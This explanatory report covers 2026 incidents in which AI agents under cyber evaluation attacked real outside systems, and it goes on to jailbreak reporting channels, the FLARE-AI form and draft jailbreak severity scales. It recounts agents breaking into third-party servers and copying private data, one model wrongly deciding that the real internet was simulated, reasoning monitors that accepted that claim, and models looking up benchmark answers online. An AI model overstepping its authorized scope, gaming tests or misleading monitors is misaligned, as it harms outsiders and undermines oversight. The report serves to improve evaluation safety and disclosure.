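AISI's security staff noticed unusual outgoing traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and shut down every run within an hour. The agents never tried to break out of the sandbox, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against confusing the incident with an escape. The distinction affects the remedy. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, Irregular needed to check that its barrier was closed, and AISI needed to limit what agents could do with the access it gave them.

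### Rules that follow from the cases

Testers should check before every run that the sandbox is closed. In Irregular's environments, even a simple connection test from inside might have revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to verify the configuration each time. Testers should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. These checks can't catch everything. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents used flaws nobody knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group cited in *Policy Pulse*, recommends blocking all outgoing connections, keeping live credentials out of the test, and treating the model as a capable insider who might attack.

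Every detail of a target that an agent could look up should be fictitious. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a case, possibly in the same challenge, in which a made-up company shared its name with a real website. Testers can avoid this by using domain endings such as .example and .test, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. Software names need the same care. Mythos 5's upload began with a fictional document that referred to the real PyPI registry.

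The prompt should state what the model may and may not attack. Anthropic's prompts had stated that Claude had no internet access. This was false, and it gave the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".

The task should also be solvable within those limits. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the ExploitGym tasks (198 of 898), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents that went outside the limits were stuck on their tasks. AISI also found errors that made some of its tasks seem impossible, though agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

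Testers need controls that still work when a model ignores its instructions, because clear instructions help some models more than others. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic reran it with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it has since concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward continuing the task.

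One such control is live monitoring. OpenAI had systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. AISI relied on general security monitoring, and Anthropic mostly reviewed samples of test records afterward. Monitors should also check commands and network traffic, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading. When Anthropic tried new reasoning monitors on its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions before they run, caught such behavior reliably.

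Testers also need a rehearsed stop procedure and a named person who can use it. AISI's procedure took an hour. OpenAI restarted its tests after the July 5 incident, and agents were back on the internet by July 8. The company is now writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Anthropic's new classifier is faster because it ends the task automatically and then alerts a person. The model also needs a way to stop. In Anthropic's January case, the model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

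If a model takes someone's data, the tester should keep as little of it as possible. Investigators need the agent's logs, but they seldom need an outsider's customer records. OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. A reasonable rule would require testers to immediately restrict access to such data, tell the owner what it contains, and delete it when the owner agrees. Anthropic's new practices for outside testers cover isolation, checks before the run, scope and monitoring, but include no rule on data taken by a model or on notifying victims.

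Victims need notice quickly, and the dates show where the time went.

| Case | First attack on outsiders | Tester identified it | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | By July 11 | July 20 | By July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April for the earliest | July 24 | July 27, with one organization still out of reach on July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Before publication |
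| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | GitHub, before publication on August 4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic notified people within days of discovering what had happened. Most of the delay came before discovery, when nobody was watching the runs closely enough to notice. A notification deadline that starts at discovery will therefore do little for victims unless the tester also monitors its tests.

One named organization should be responsible for each run. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says either company could have caught it. Outsiders also need to know whom to call. Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until five days after its announcement. If a test needs internet access, the tester could send all its traffic through addresses registered in its own name and block services that hide where traffic comes from.

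### The AEF-1 standard and the SAFE draft

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside testers. Under requirement 5.4, they must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, has applied this requirement in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy covers flaws in the AI systems that Transluce tests, so it would not help a tester whose model had broken into a stranger's server. It also allows for contracts with developers that prevent Transluce from following its usual practice. Such a contract may be acceptable when it keeps a flaw in the developer's own model secret, but no tester should sign one that could delay a warning to someone whose systems a model has entered.

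The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) deals more directly with the 2026 cases. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which formed on July 27, published the draft on August 4, when it had more than 120 members. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system accessed or exploited someone else's system without authorization or breached confidential information. They would also have to report an agent that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected the probing was unauthorized, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft sets time limits, including 72 hours for notifying customers. The organizations that models attacked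 in 2026 had not hired the testers, so there needs to be an equally firm deadline for notifying non-customers.

SAFE would also collect reports of near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's voluntary, confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of how an industry can learn from mistakes. Such a system could warn other AI companies about incidents like the message board that an OpenAI team saw in May.

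Confidential sharing works less well once someone has been harmed, because companies may prefer to keep the worst cases quiet. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and covers both thresholds for mandatory reporting and channels for voluntary reporting. AI testing probably needs mandatory reporting of break-ins and voluntary reporting of near misses. SAFE is designed for learning rather than enforcement, and government agencies would take part only as observers. As of August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance, so the draft would not have bound the developers whose models caused most of the known incidents.

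Independent investigators can check a tester's own account if they get enough access. OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the warning signs in May and the alert on July 19. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic's later, broader agreement with METR covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

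### What isolation costs

Testers had reasons to accept some of these risks. OpenAI (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could find their own tools and work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. A sealed test may underestimate a model's hacking ability, and if the developer then releases the model with weak safeguards, far more outsiders could suffer than in a test that goes wrong.

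However, an open internet connection can make a test less accurate. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. If a model scores lower in a sealed test, part of the drop may therefore come from the model being unable to cheat, rather than from the test being less realistic.

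Testers can keep much of the realism without giving agents full internet access. They can install the necessary tools in advance or allow connections only to approved sites. AISI used such fine-grained controls in all its other tests and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, where staff will have to justify internet access each time. When outside testers of pre-release models need internet access, Anthropic will work with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

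Testers could also keep more of a model's normal setup. On ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it used ChatGPT's standard harness and system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a user's request). Testers might keep both and switch off only the classifiers that would block the task, but they would need to check whether the harness and prompt lowered the model's score.

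More convincing simulations could give a model less reason to believe that any system is real. Anthropic's research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. As simulations improve, testers will have to depend more on network limits and less on the model's judgment.

These controls take time and money. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models while it prepared the new rules, and OpenAI accepted slower research. A small testing group would find it harder to afford live monitoring and hardened sandboxes, so the rules should depend on what a test lets the model do. Anthropic applies its practices in full to partners who run hacking tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents on models with reduced safeguards, but not to customers using safeguarded models like Fable 5. Someone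 who only reads a jailbroken model's answers isn't running an agent that could reach an outsider's server. A researcher who lets the model run commands needs an isolated machine, a written scope and a reliable way to stop the model, even when using an ordinary account.

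## Where to report a jailbreak, and how the report reaches every affected developer

Where a researcher should report a jailbreak depends on who built the model and what the jailbreak unblocks, and some jailbreaks have no suitable channel. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the researcher usually has to report it to each company separately.

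### Channels at each developer

Anthropic's terms depend on the type of harm. For biological threats, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, compared with up to $25,000 in a 2025 program. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic then gives them a set of harmful biological questions, and a jailbreak qualifies if it draws detailed answers across the set. Participants also get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the same classifiers that ordinary users face, which the company's verified access program doesn't offer.

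For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne when Fable 5 returned in July. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA. Finders may report the same jailbreak to other companies and can publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between cyber and biology better than the severity of the risk does, since the government had just suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. That is plausible, though Anthropic also has a better reason for secrecy in biology, where nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a weapon the way software companies can patch the flaws a model exposes.

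Anthropic named only Fable 5 when it announced the cyber program. It has since released other models, including Opus 5.5, so someone who jailbreaks one of those should ask whether the program's terms apply before relying on them.

Anthropic offers a weaker channel for reporting other jailbreaks of Claude. Its May 2026 policy for the ordinary bug bounty puts jailbreaks out of scope, and Anthropic asks finders to email them to a separate address with enough detail to reproduce them. For in-scope software flaws, the company promises to reply within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules. It does not say whether either promise covers a jailbreak sent to the other address. The policy's rule for identifying researchers would suit jailbreak testing. Researchers must open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne name in each request,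 which lets Anthropic tell their traffic from an attacker's.

OpenAI also has a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which likewise requires an application and an NDA. Its bounty for software flaws is larger. In November, OpenAI raised the top payout to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). For other harmful answers, OpenAI has a general form that any user can fill in. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that this form had no process for sharing reports with other affected companies or making them public. Someone who gets an OpenAI model to write attack code may have no better official channel than this form.

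Google's vulnerability program defines four categories of attacks that work through prompts and covers three, but it sends reports of harmful content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two channels inside Google's product. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", which produced no acknowledgment. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, where Google states that it may take no action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak works, which an engineer would need to know to fix it.

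As of August, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. SpaceXAI asks people to email problems with its models to a safety address. Barton-Cooper says he emailed that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. The company may have acted without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether the danger remains.

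| Channel | What it accepts | Who can submit | Reward | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, cyber program | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No |
| Anthropic, email | Other jailbreaks | Anyone | None promised | None mentioned |
| OpenAI, weapons bounty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Yes | Yes |
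| OpenAI, content form | Harmful answers | Any user | None promised | None mentioned |
| Google, in-product feedback | Harmful or unlawful answers | Any user | None promised | None mentioned |
| SpaceXAI, email | Problems with its models | Anyone | None promised | None mentioned |

Personal contacts can matter more than any of these channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to approach people on the right teams to get their findings noticed. Gleave reports that developers listen to FAR.AI, but even then they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. A student with no contacts would presumably have less success reporting the same jailbreak.

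### What a usable report contains

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need a report to include more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, some with a mode for longer reasoning, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Safeguards may differ between these versions and access routes. A report should identify the exact version, how the finder accessed it, the settings, and the date and time of the test. The finder's country can also matter, because it may determine the developer's legal duties.

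The report should give the success rate as a count, such as 8 successes in 40 separate conversations. It should also describe the harm concretely. "The model wrote malicious code" is much less useful than a statement that the model wrote an exploit for a named type of flaw and that the exploit worked on the finder's own isolated machine.

Finders should list any other models they tried, including those on which the jailbreak failed. Even 40 failures in a row don't prove that a model is safe, because some jailbreaks work only rarely. They should also send each model the same request without the jailbreak. Anthropic checked Amazon's finding about Fable 5 and found that several weaker models could produce the same results. If a second model answers the plain request, the first model's jailbreak gives attackers less than it seemed to, and the finder hasn't discovered a second jailbreak.

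The report should usually leave out the dangerous answer. A finder can describe it, redact the screenshots and give the conversation's identifier, which the developer can use to look up the full text in its own records. The prompts are harder to handle, because an engineer needs them to reproduce the jailbreak but an attacker would want them too. They should go in a separate encrypted file that only the team fixing the jailbreak can open, and the report's title and summary shouldn't reveal the method.

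A report is also more useful if it states who else has received it and when the finder plans to publish. Organizations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know about publication plans to decide what to handle first. Among the operators of the 12 reporting systems the researchers studied, only CERT/CC and Google asked about them.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an open-source website meant to replace this collection of forms with a single one. It grew out of the 2025 proposal that Longpre and Appel summarized, and its creators released a demo in July 2026.

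The researchers began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to AI developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Google and Anthropic. The others included coordinators such as CERT/CC, public databases of AI failures, and an OECD reporting framework that has no public form yet. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organizations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect those competitors.

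The comparison was made between July 2025 and January 2026, and some details have changed since. For instance, Anthropic has closed its older disclosure program and now sends people to its bug bounty.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. Nine worked at companies that develop or host AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and 14 were academics. Finders wanted a short form, because a long one would discourage people from reporting. Recipients wanted more detail, so that they could confirm a flaw without a long exchange of emails. The form is meant to satisfy both groups by requiring only six fields, offering up to 30, and showing only the questions that fit the case.

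The reporting form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material can be a crime. Otherwise, the form uses the first two answers to sort the report into one of four types, such as a vulnerability or a security incident.

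The required fields cover the affected system, the type of flaw, its impact, a description, the date and an identifier for the reporter, who doesn't have to give contact details. Optional fields include steps to reproduce the flaw, figures on how often it occurs and plans for publication. The experts also changed a section title in an early version from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original sounded as if the finder was admitting to wrongdoing. The new title is less alarming, but it gives the finder no legal protection.

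At the end, the website produces a file that other organizations' software can read, and it suggests who should receive the file. If the report names a model, the suggestions include that model's developer. The finder can accept or change the suggestions, or just download the file. By default, FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

Much of the delivery system was unfinished at launch. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the demo delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For everyone else, it produced the file and a list of recipients, and the finder had to send the report. Selecting a developer's name therefore does not guarantee that the developer will receive the report.

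One of the connections leads to VINCE, the online system CERT/CC uses to handle software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and a related team for AI security incidents review a report sent there and, if they think the case warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that build products on their models. They can also assign CVE numbers and publish notes for users. Most jailbreaks don't fit the usual CVE definition, so a published note seems more likely than a CVE number.

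Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. This helped the team correct confusing terms and add missing options. The team did not test whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, and leaves that to future research.

### One report, three developers

Suppose a researcher named Dana finds a jailbreak that gets AI models to write working attack code for a practice server she owns. She tries it 40 times on models from three developers.

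| Developer | Successes in 40 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 14 |
| C | 2 | 59 |

The last column assumes that Dana's results match the true success rates and that attempts are independent.

Dana opens FLARE-AI and answers that nobody has been harmed yet, that an attacker could use the flaw, and that it doesn't involve abuse material. The website treats her case as a vulnerability report. She selects the three models, chooses the type of flaw and impact, and adds her table, the test dates and the conversation identifiers. She writes that she has told nobody else and wants to publish after a fix. She leaves out the attack code and the prompts, but offers to send the prompts encrypted.

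The website then suggests sending the report to the three developers, CERT/CC and possibly one or more databases of AI flaws. Some of these databases are public, and an entry there could alert attackers before anyone has fixed the problem. FLARE-AI's design would give databases only the public part of a report and reserve the technical details for developers, but Dana would still be safer leaving the databases off the list until the embargo ends.

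Dana's report reaches CERT/CC through VINCE. If none of the three developers accepts reports from FLARE-AI yet, they receive nothing at first. CERT/CC's staff check whether the case is worth coordinating and ask Dana for the prompts. If they take it on, they can contact all three developers on the same day and help them agree on when to publish. They can also warn a company Dana may not have known about, which sells a coding assistant based on B's model.

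CERT/CC may also decline the case, in which case Dana would have to contact the developers herself. Suppose developer A has an open program like Anthropic's for Fable 5, B accepts jailbreaks only through a bounty with an NDA, and C has a general safety email address. Dana should write to A and C before she signs anything with B, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that current bounty NDAs don't clearly allow a finder to tell other affected developers.

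The order matters for security too. If A fixes the jailbreak and announces it before C knows about it, attackers may work out the method from the announcement and use it against C's model. Dana could prevent this by notifying all three on the same day, but she would have to follow three sets of rules and hold three separate conversations. Zhu and colleagues estimate that just filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organizations can take a day or more.

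### Sharing between developers

Developers could also pass reports to each other. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an agreement among its member companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share this kind of information. A member that receives a jailbreak report could warn the others and share the data it used to block the jailbreak. This could be faster than waiting for the finder to contact each company, and the information would stay among people who already work on safeguards.

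But the finder can't control whether this happens. A developer may not want competitors to know that its safeguards failed, or may judge the finding too minor to pass on. Companies outside the Forum may also hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement much more and to publish how often they do, which would let outsiders judge whether it works. Until then, a finder should treat such sharing as a possible extra benefit and still report to every affected company.

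### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modeled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, check finders' identities and grade every jailbreak against the same standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the developers a limited time to fix the problem. Once the embargo ended, it would help finders publish and pay them from a fund supported by developers. It would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks affected each model and how long fixes took.

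FLARE-AI would be only part of such a system, because it can prepare and route a report but doesn't test the jailbreak, settle disputes or follow up with a developer that doesn't reply. CERT/CC can do some of this work, but it would need specialists to judge, for instance, whether an answer about a pathogen was dangerous. The clearinghouse would hire or consult such specialists so that a finder wouldn't have to rely on the developer's view of how serious the problem was.

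The main advantage of reporting to a shared body, rather than directly to a developer, is that no single developer could suppress a finding. A dated notice from a body that has also informed two competitors would be much harder to ignore than an email to a safety address, particularly if the body publishes each company's response time. Finders would also not have to choose between signing one company's NDA and warning the others.

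The most serious objection to a clearinghouse is that it would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues warn that putting information about unfixed flaws in one place creates a target for attackers, which is why FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. A thief who broke into one developer's inbox might get methods that work on that company's models, but one who broke into the clearinghouse could get methods for nearly all the leading models, along with notes on which flaws were still unfixed.

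Mozilla's 0DIN, for example, already keeps a collection like this. It pays researchers for jailbreaks, catalogs them and runs them against each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, June 2026) reported that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. These are 0DIN's own figures, and the suspension of Fable 5 cut that model's test short, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. 0DIN also sells a scanner for AI security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing them.

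The catalog still shows why a clearinghouse would want to keep old jailbreaks. Developers can use them to train classifiers and to check that a new model hasn't brought back a problem that an earlier fix solved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to host shared data for these purposes. Deleting every method after a fix would be safer but would give up much of this benefit.

A clearinghouse could limit the damage from a theft by keeping the prompts offline, encrypting them separately for each developer, and storing only the affected models, dates and severity in its main database. Its graders would still need to read the prompts, so some risk would remain.

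Developers may also refuse to take part because they fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report may hope to argue that it didn't know about the danger. They suggest that this could explain some of the silence finders encounter. They also point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that liability worries at least one developer, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that this worry led OpenAI or any other company to ignore reports.

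A clearinghouse could make this fear worse, because the developer wouldn't control its records. But ignoring a reported jailbreak is also legally risky. If criminals later used it, a developer with a record of receiving a clear warning and doing nothing could look worse in court than one with a record of fixing the flaw quickly. Lawmakers could encourage developers to participate by barring plaintiffs from using a report as evidence of negligence if the developer fixed the flaw on time, while keeping developers that did nothing liable.

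Developers may find automatic notice to the government even harder to accept. After the suspension of Fable 5, a developer would have good reason to stay out of a system that notified officials of every report on the first day. The clearinghouse could confirm and grade a jailbreak before alerting officials, and alert them sooner only if attackers were already using the jailbreak or the potential harm was extreme.

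Reporting directly to the developer will probably remain better for a jailbreak that affects one model, provided the developer has an open channel and replies. It is faster, and fewer people learn the method. A coordinator is much more useful when several companies are affected, a developer doesn't respond, or the finder and developer disagree about whether there is a problem. Finders can already take such cases to CERT/CC, with or without FLARE-AI.

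## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Whoever receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgent it is. Developers can expect to make that decision many times, because their safeguards will probably never be perfect. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a peer-reviewed proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

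CVSS was designed for software vulnerabilities and gives little indication of how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic and US officials had no common scale for rating the Fable 5 finding. Two draft scales now exist. Anthropic proposed its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both apply only to jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, so neither would rate one that helps someone build a biological weapon.

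### Anthropic's four axes

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets. Ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could lead to real attacks.

| Axis | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond the tools attackers already have (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
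| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability (0) | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on the quality of the output as well as its subject. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible flaws in a program and only two are real. Anthropic would lower the score because the attacker would still need an expert to identify those two, instead of getting that expertise from the model.

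Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with AI models. A jailbreak might take a specialist a week of careful prompting and then produce an exploit that few human experts could write. It would score high on gain and low on ease. A trick that anyone can copy, but which only unblocks a beginner's tutorial, would score low on gain and high on ease.

Retries are hard to score. Anthropic asks how much human effort an attack takes, and even an unreliable jailbreak can take little effort because an attacker can write a script that repeats the prompt 100 times overnight. The main obstacle may be the developer's monitoring, which could detect the failed attempts.

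Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

Adding the scores makes more sense if they work like logarithms, where adding corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic "in spirit". On that reading, the danger is roughly the capability gained, multiplied by how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily people can use it and how many people can get it. If a jailbreak adds no capability, the product should be zero, but the sum could still include points for being broad, easy to use and public. Anthropic therefore has a separate rule that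 a score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

The sum also fails to distinguish some dangerous jailbreaks from milder ones. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis has the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. Both start at the same level, although the first gives attackers expert-level help with a severe attack and the second is mediocre in every respect.

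Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it: the jailbreak has produced an output dangerous enough to need its own response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another unfixed problem. Other reasons can also qualify, and Anthropic does not specify who makes the judgment.

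The floor stops a developer from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still choose lower scores on the axes. A zero for capability gain matters especially because it makes the other axes irrelevant. Anthropic does not make clear whether assessors can raise a rating after the scoring has stopped at zero.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software that records what Java programs do. (The researcher of the same name, whom OpenAI banned, is a separate matter.) The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers.

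Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could. The attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to defend. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero because every vulnerability scanner already detects it, so the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell's CVSS base score is 10.0, the maximum, and better scanners have not lowered it. That is reasonable because the score describes what can happen to a server that still has the flaw. The CJS scale instead describes how much an attacker gains from the model, which can fall to nothing over time even if some servers remain unpatched.

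The 2021 case also shows how much the draft relies on judgment. A jailbreak that worked only for Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, and if a trusted finder kept it secret, it would also score zero for discoverability. The total might then be modest even though the jailbreak had just exposed one of the worst software flaws on record. An assessor would have to raise the level, and Anthropic's example of a new critical flaw in widely deployed software clearly supports doing so.

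Known flaws are safe and convenient to test on, but existing tools can find most of them, so a jailbreak shown only on known flaws will tend to score zero, even if it might work well on harder ones. Testers could avoid this by planting new flaws of varying difficulty in private code, which would show how well the jailbreak works on harder flaws without endangering a real product.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

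The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, has a framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Kumari's *Explained* lists the four components. Capability gain is the new or restricted capability that the jailbreak unlocks, and capability scope is how broad or powerful that capability is. Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice, and ease of discovery is how easily others can find and reproduce it.

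Each component gets a score from 0 to 3, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The Forum groups the components into severity (how bad the result could be) and likelihood (how probable it is that someone will cause it). It uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating.

The ceiling has a similar effect to Anthropic's zero rule, but it is more gradual. A jailbreak that adds little to existing tools can't reach a high rating just because it is public and easy to use. The floor covers the opposite case, which Anthropic leaves to judgment. If a jailbreak helps attackers a great deal, its rating can't fall very low just because it is narrow or hard to find. The Forum's method therefore seems better suited than Anthropic's to rating a secret jailbreak with expert-level results.

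| | Anthropic's CJS draft | Forum's framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain and breadth | Capability gain and capability scope |
| How soon it could cause harm | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Ease of deployment and ease of discovery |
| Scores | Four axes added together, with capability gain scored up to 4 | Four components, each scored 0 to 3, in severity and likelihood groups |
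| Special role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Baseline | Tools available at the time of assessment | Also moves as available tools improve |
| Status | Early draft, open to comment | Open to comment until December 21, 2026 |

Ferreira reports that the Forum advises people not to rely on its framework yet. The Forum intends to test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and refine it. A finder could still use the four components to organize a report, but shouldn't expect a developer to accept the resulting rating.

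### Scoring Amazon's finding

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 is a good test of both scales because people disagreed strongly about it. The bypass got the model to identify flaws and write one proof of concept. Anthropic said weaker public models could do the same.

If Anthropic's comparison was sound, the capability gain is zero, so the finding is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and the other axes don't need to be scored. On the Forum's scale, the ceiling should keep its rating at or near the bottom.

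That zero assumes that Anthropic's test results are accurate and that the weaker models were about as reliable as Fable. Suppose Fable found a particular flaw in 15 of 20 attempts with the bypass, and a weaker model found it in one of 20. Both can find the flaw, but an attacker would need between one and two attempts on average with Fable and 20 with the other model. An attacker who didn't know where the flaw was would also have to sort through the weaker model's wrong answers. Without Anthropic's attempt counts, outsiders can't rule out a difference like this.

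The other assumption is that Amazon's examples represent the most the bypass can do. If the same method also worked on much harder tasks, where weaker models fail, the comparison would understate what the bypass makes possible.

Someone who doubts either assumption has to score all four components. The scores below are rough because they are based on Moussouris's summary of Amazon's paper, and they suppose that the bypass gives attackers a small advantage over using other models.

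| Component | Anthropic's scale | Forum's scale | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 1 | Fable is somewhat more reliable than weaker models, or finds slightly harder flaws |
| Breadth or scope | Low, but above 0 | 1 | The bypass works on several flaws but mostly for one task, finding them |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Medium | 2 | Presenting the task as ordinary programming takes little skill, but a proof of concept is not yet a full attack |
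| Discoverability or ease of discovery | 0 or the maximum | 0 to 3 | Depends on whether secrecy or ease of finding counts for more |

On these assumptions, the finding would probably rate low or medium on both scales. The Forum's ceiling should make a high rating unlikely, since the capability gain is only 1.

The last row shows a contradiction in Anthropic's draft. One rule gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it "might as well be public", while another gives zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Both rules fit this technique, because Amazon found it in only days and reported it privately. If the scores are simply added, the choice of rule could change the final level.

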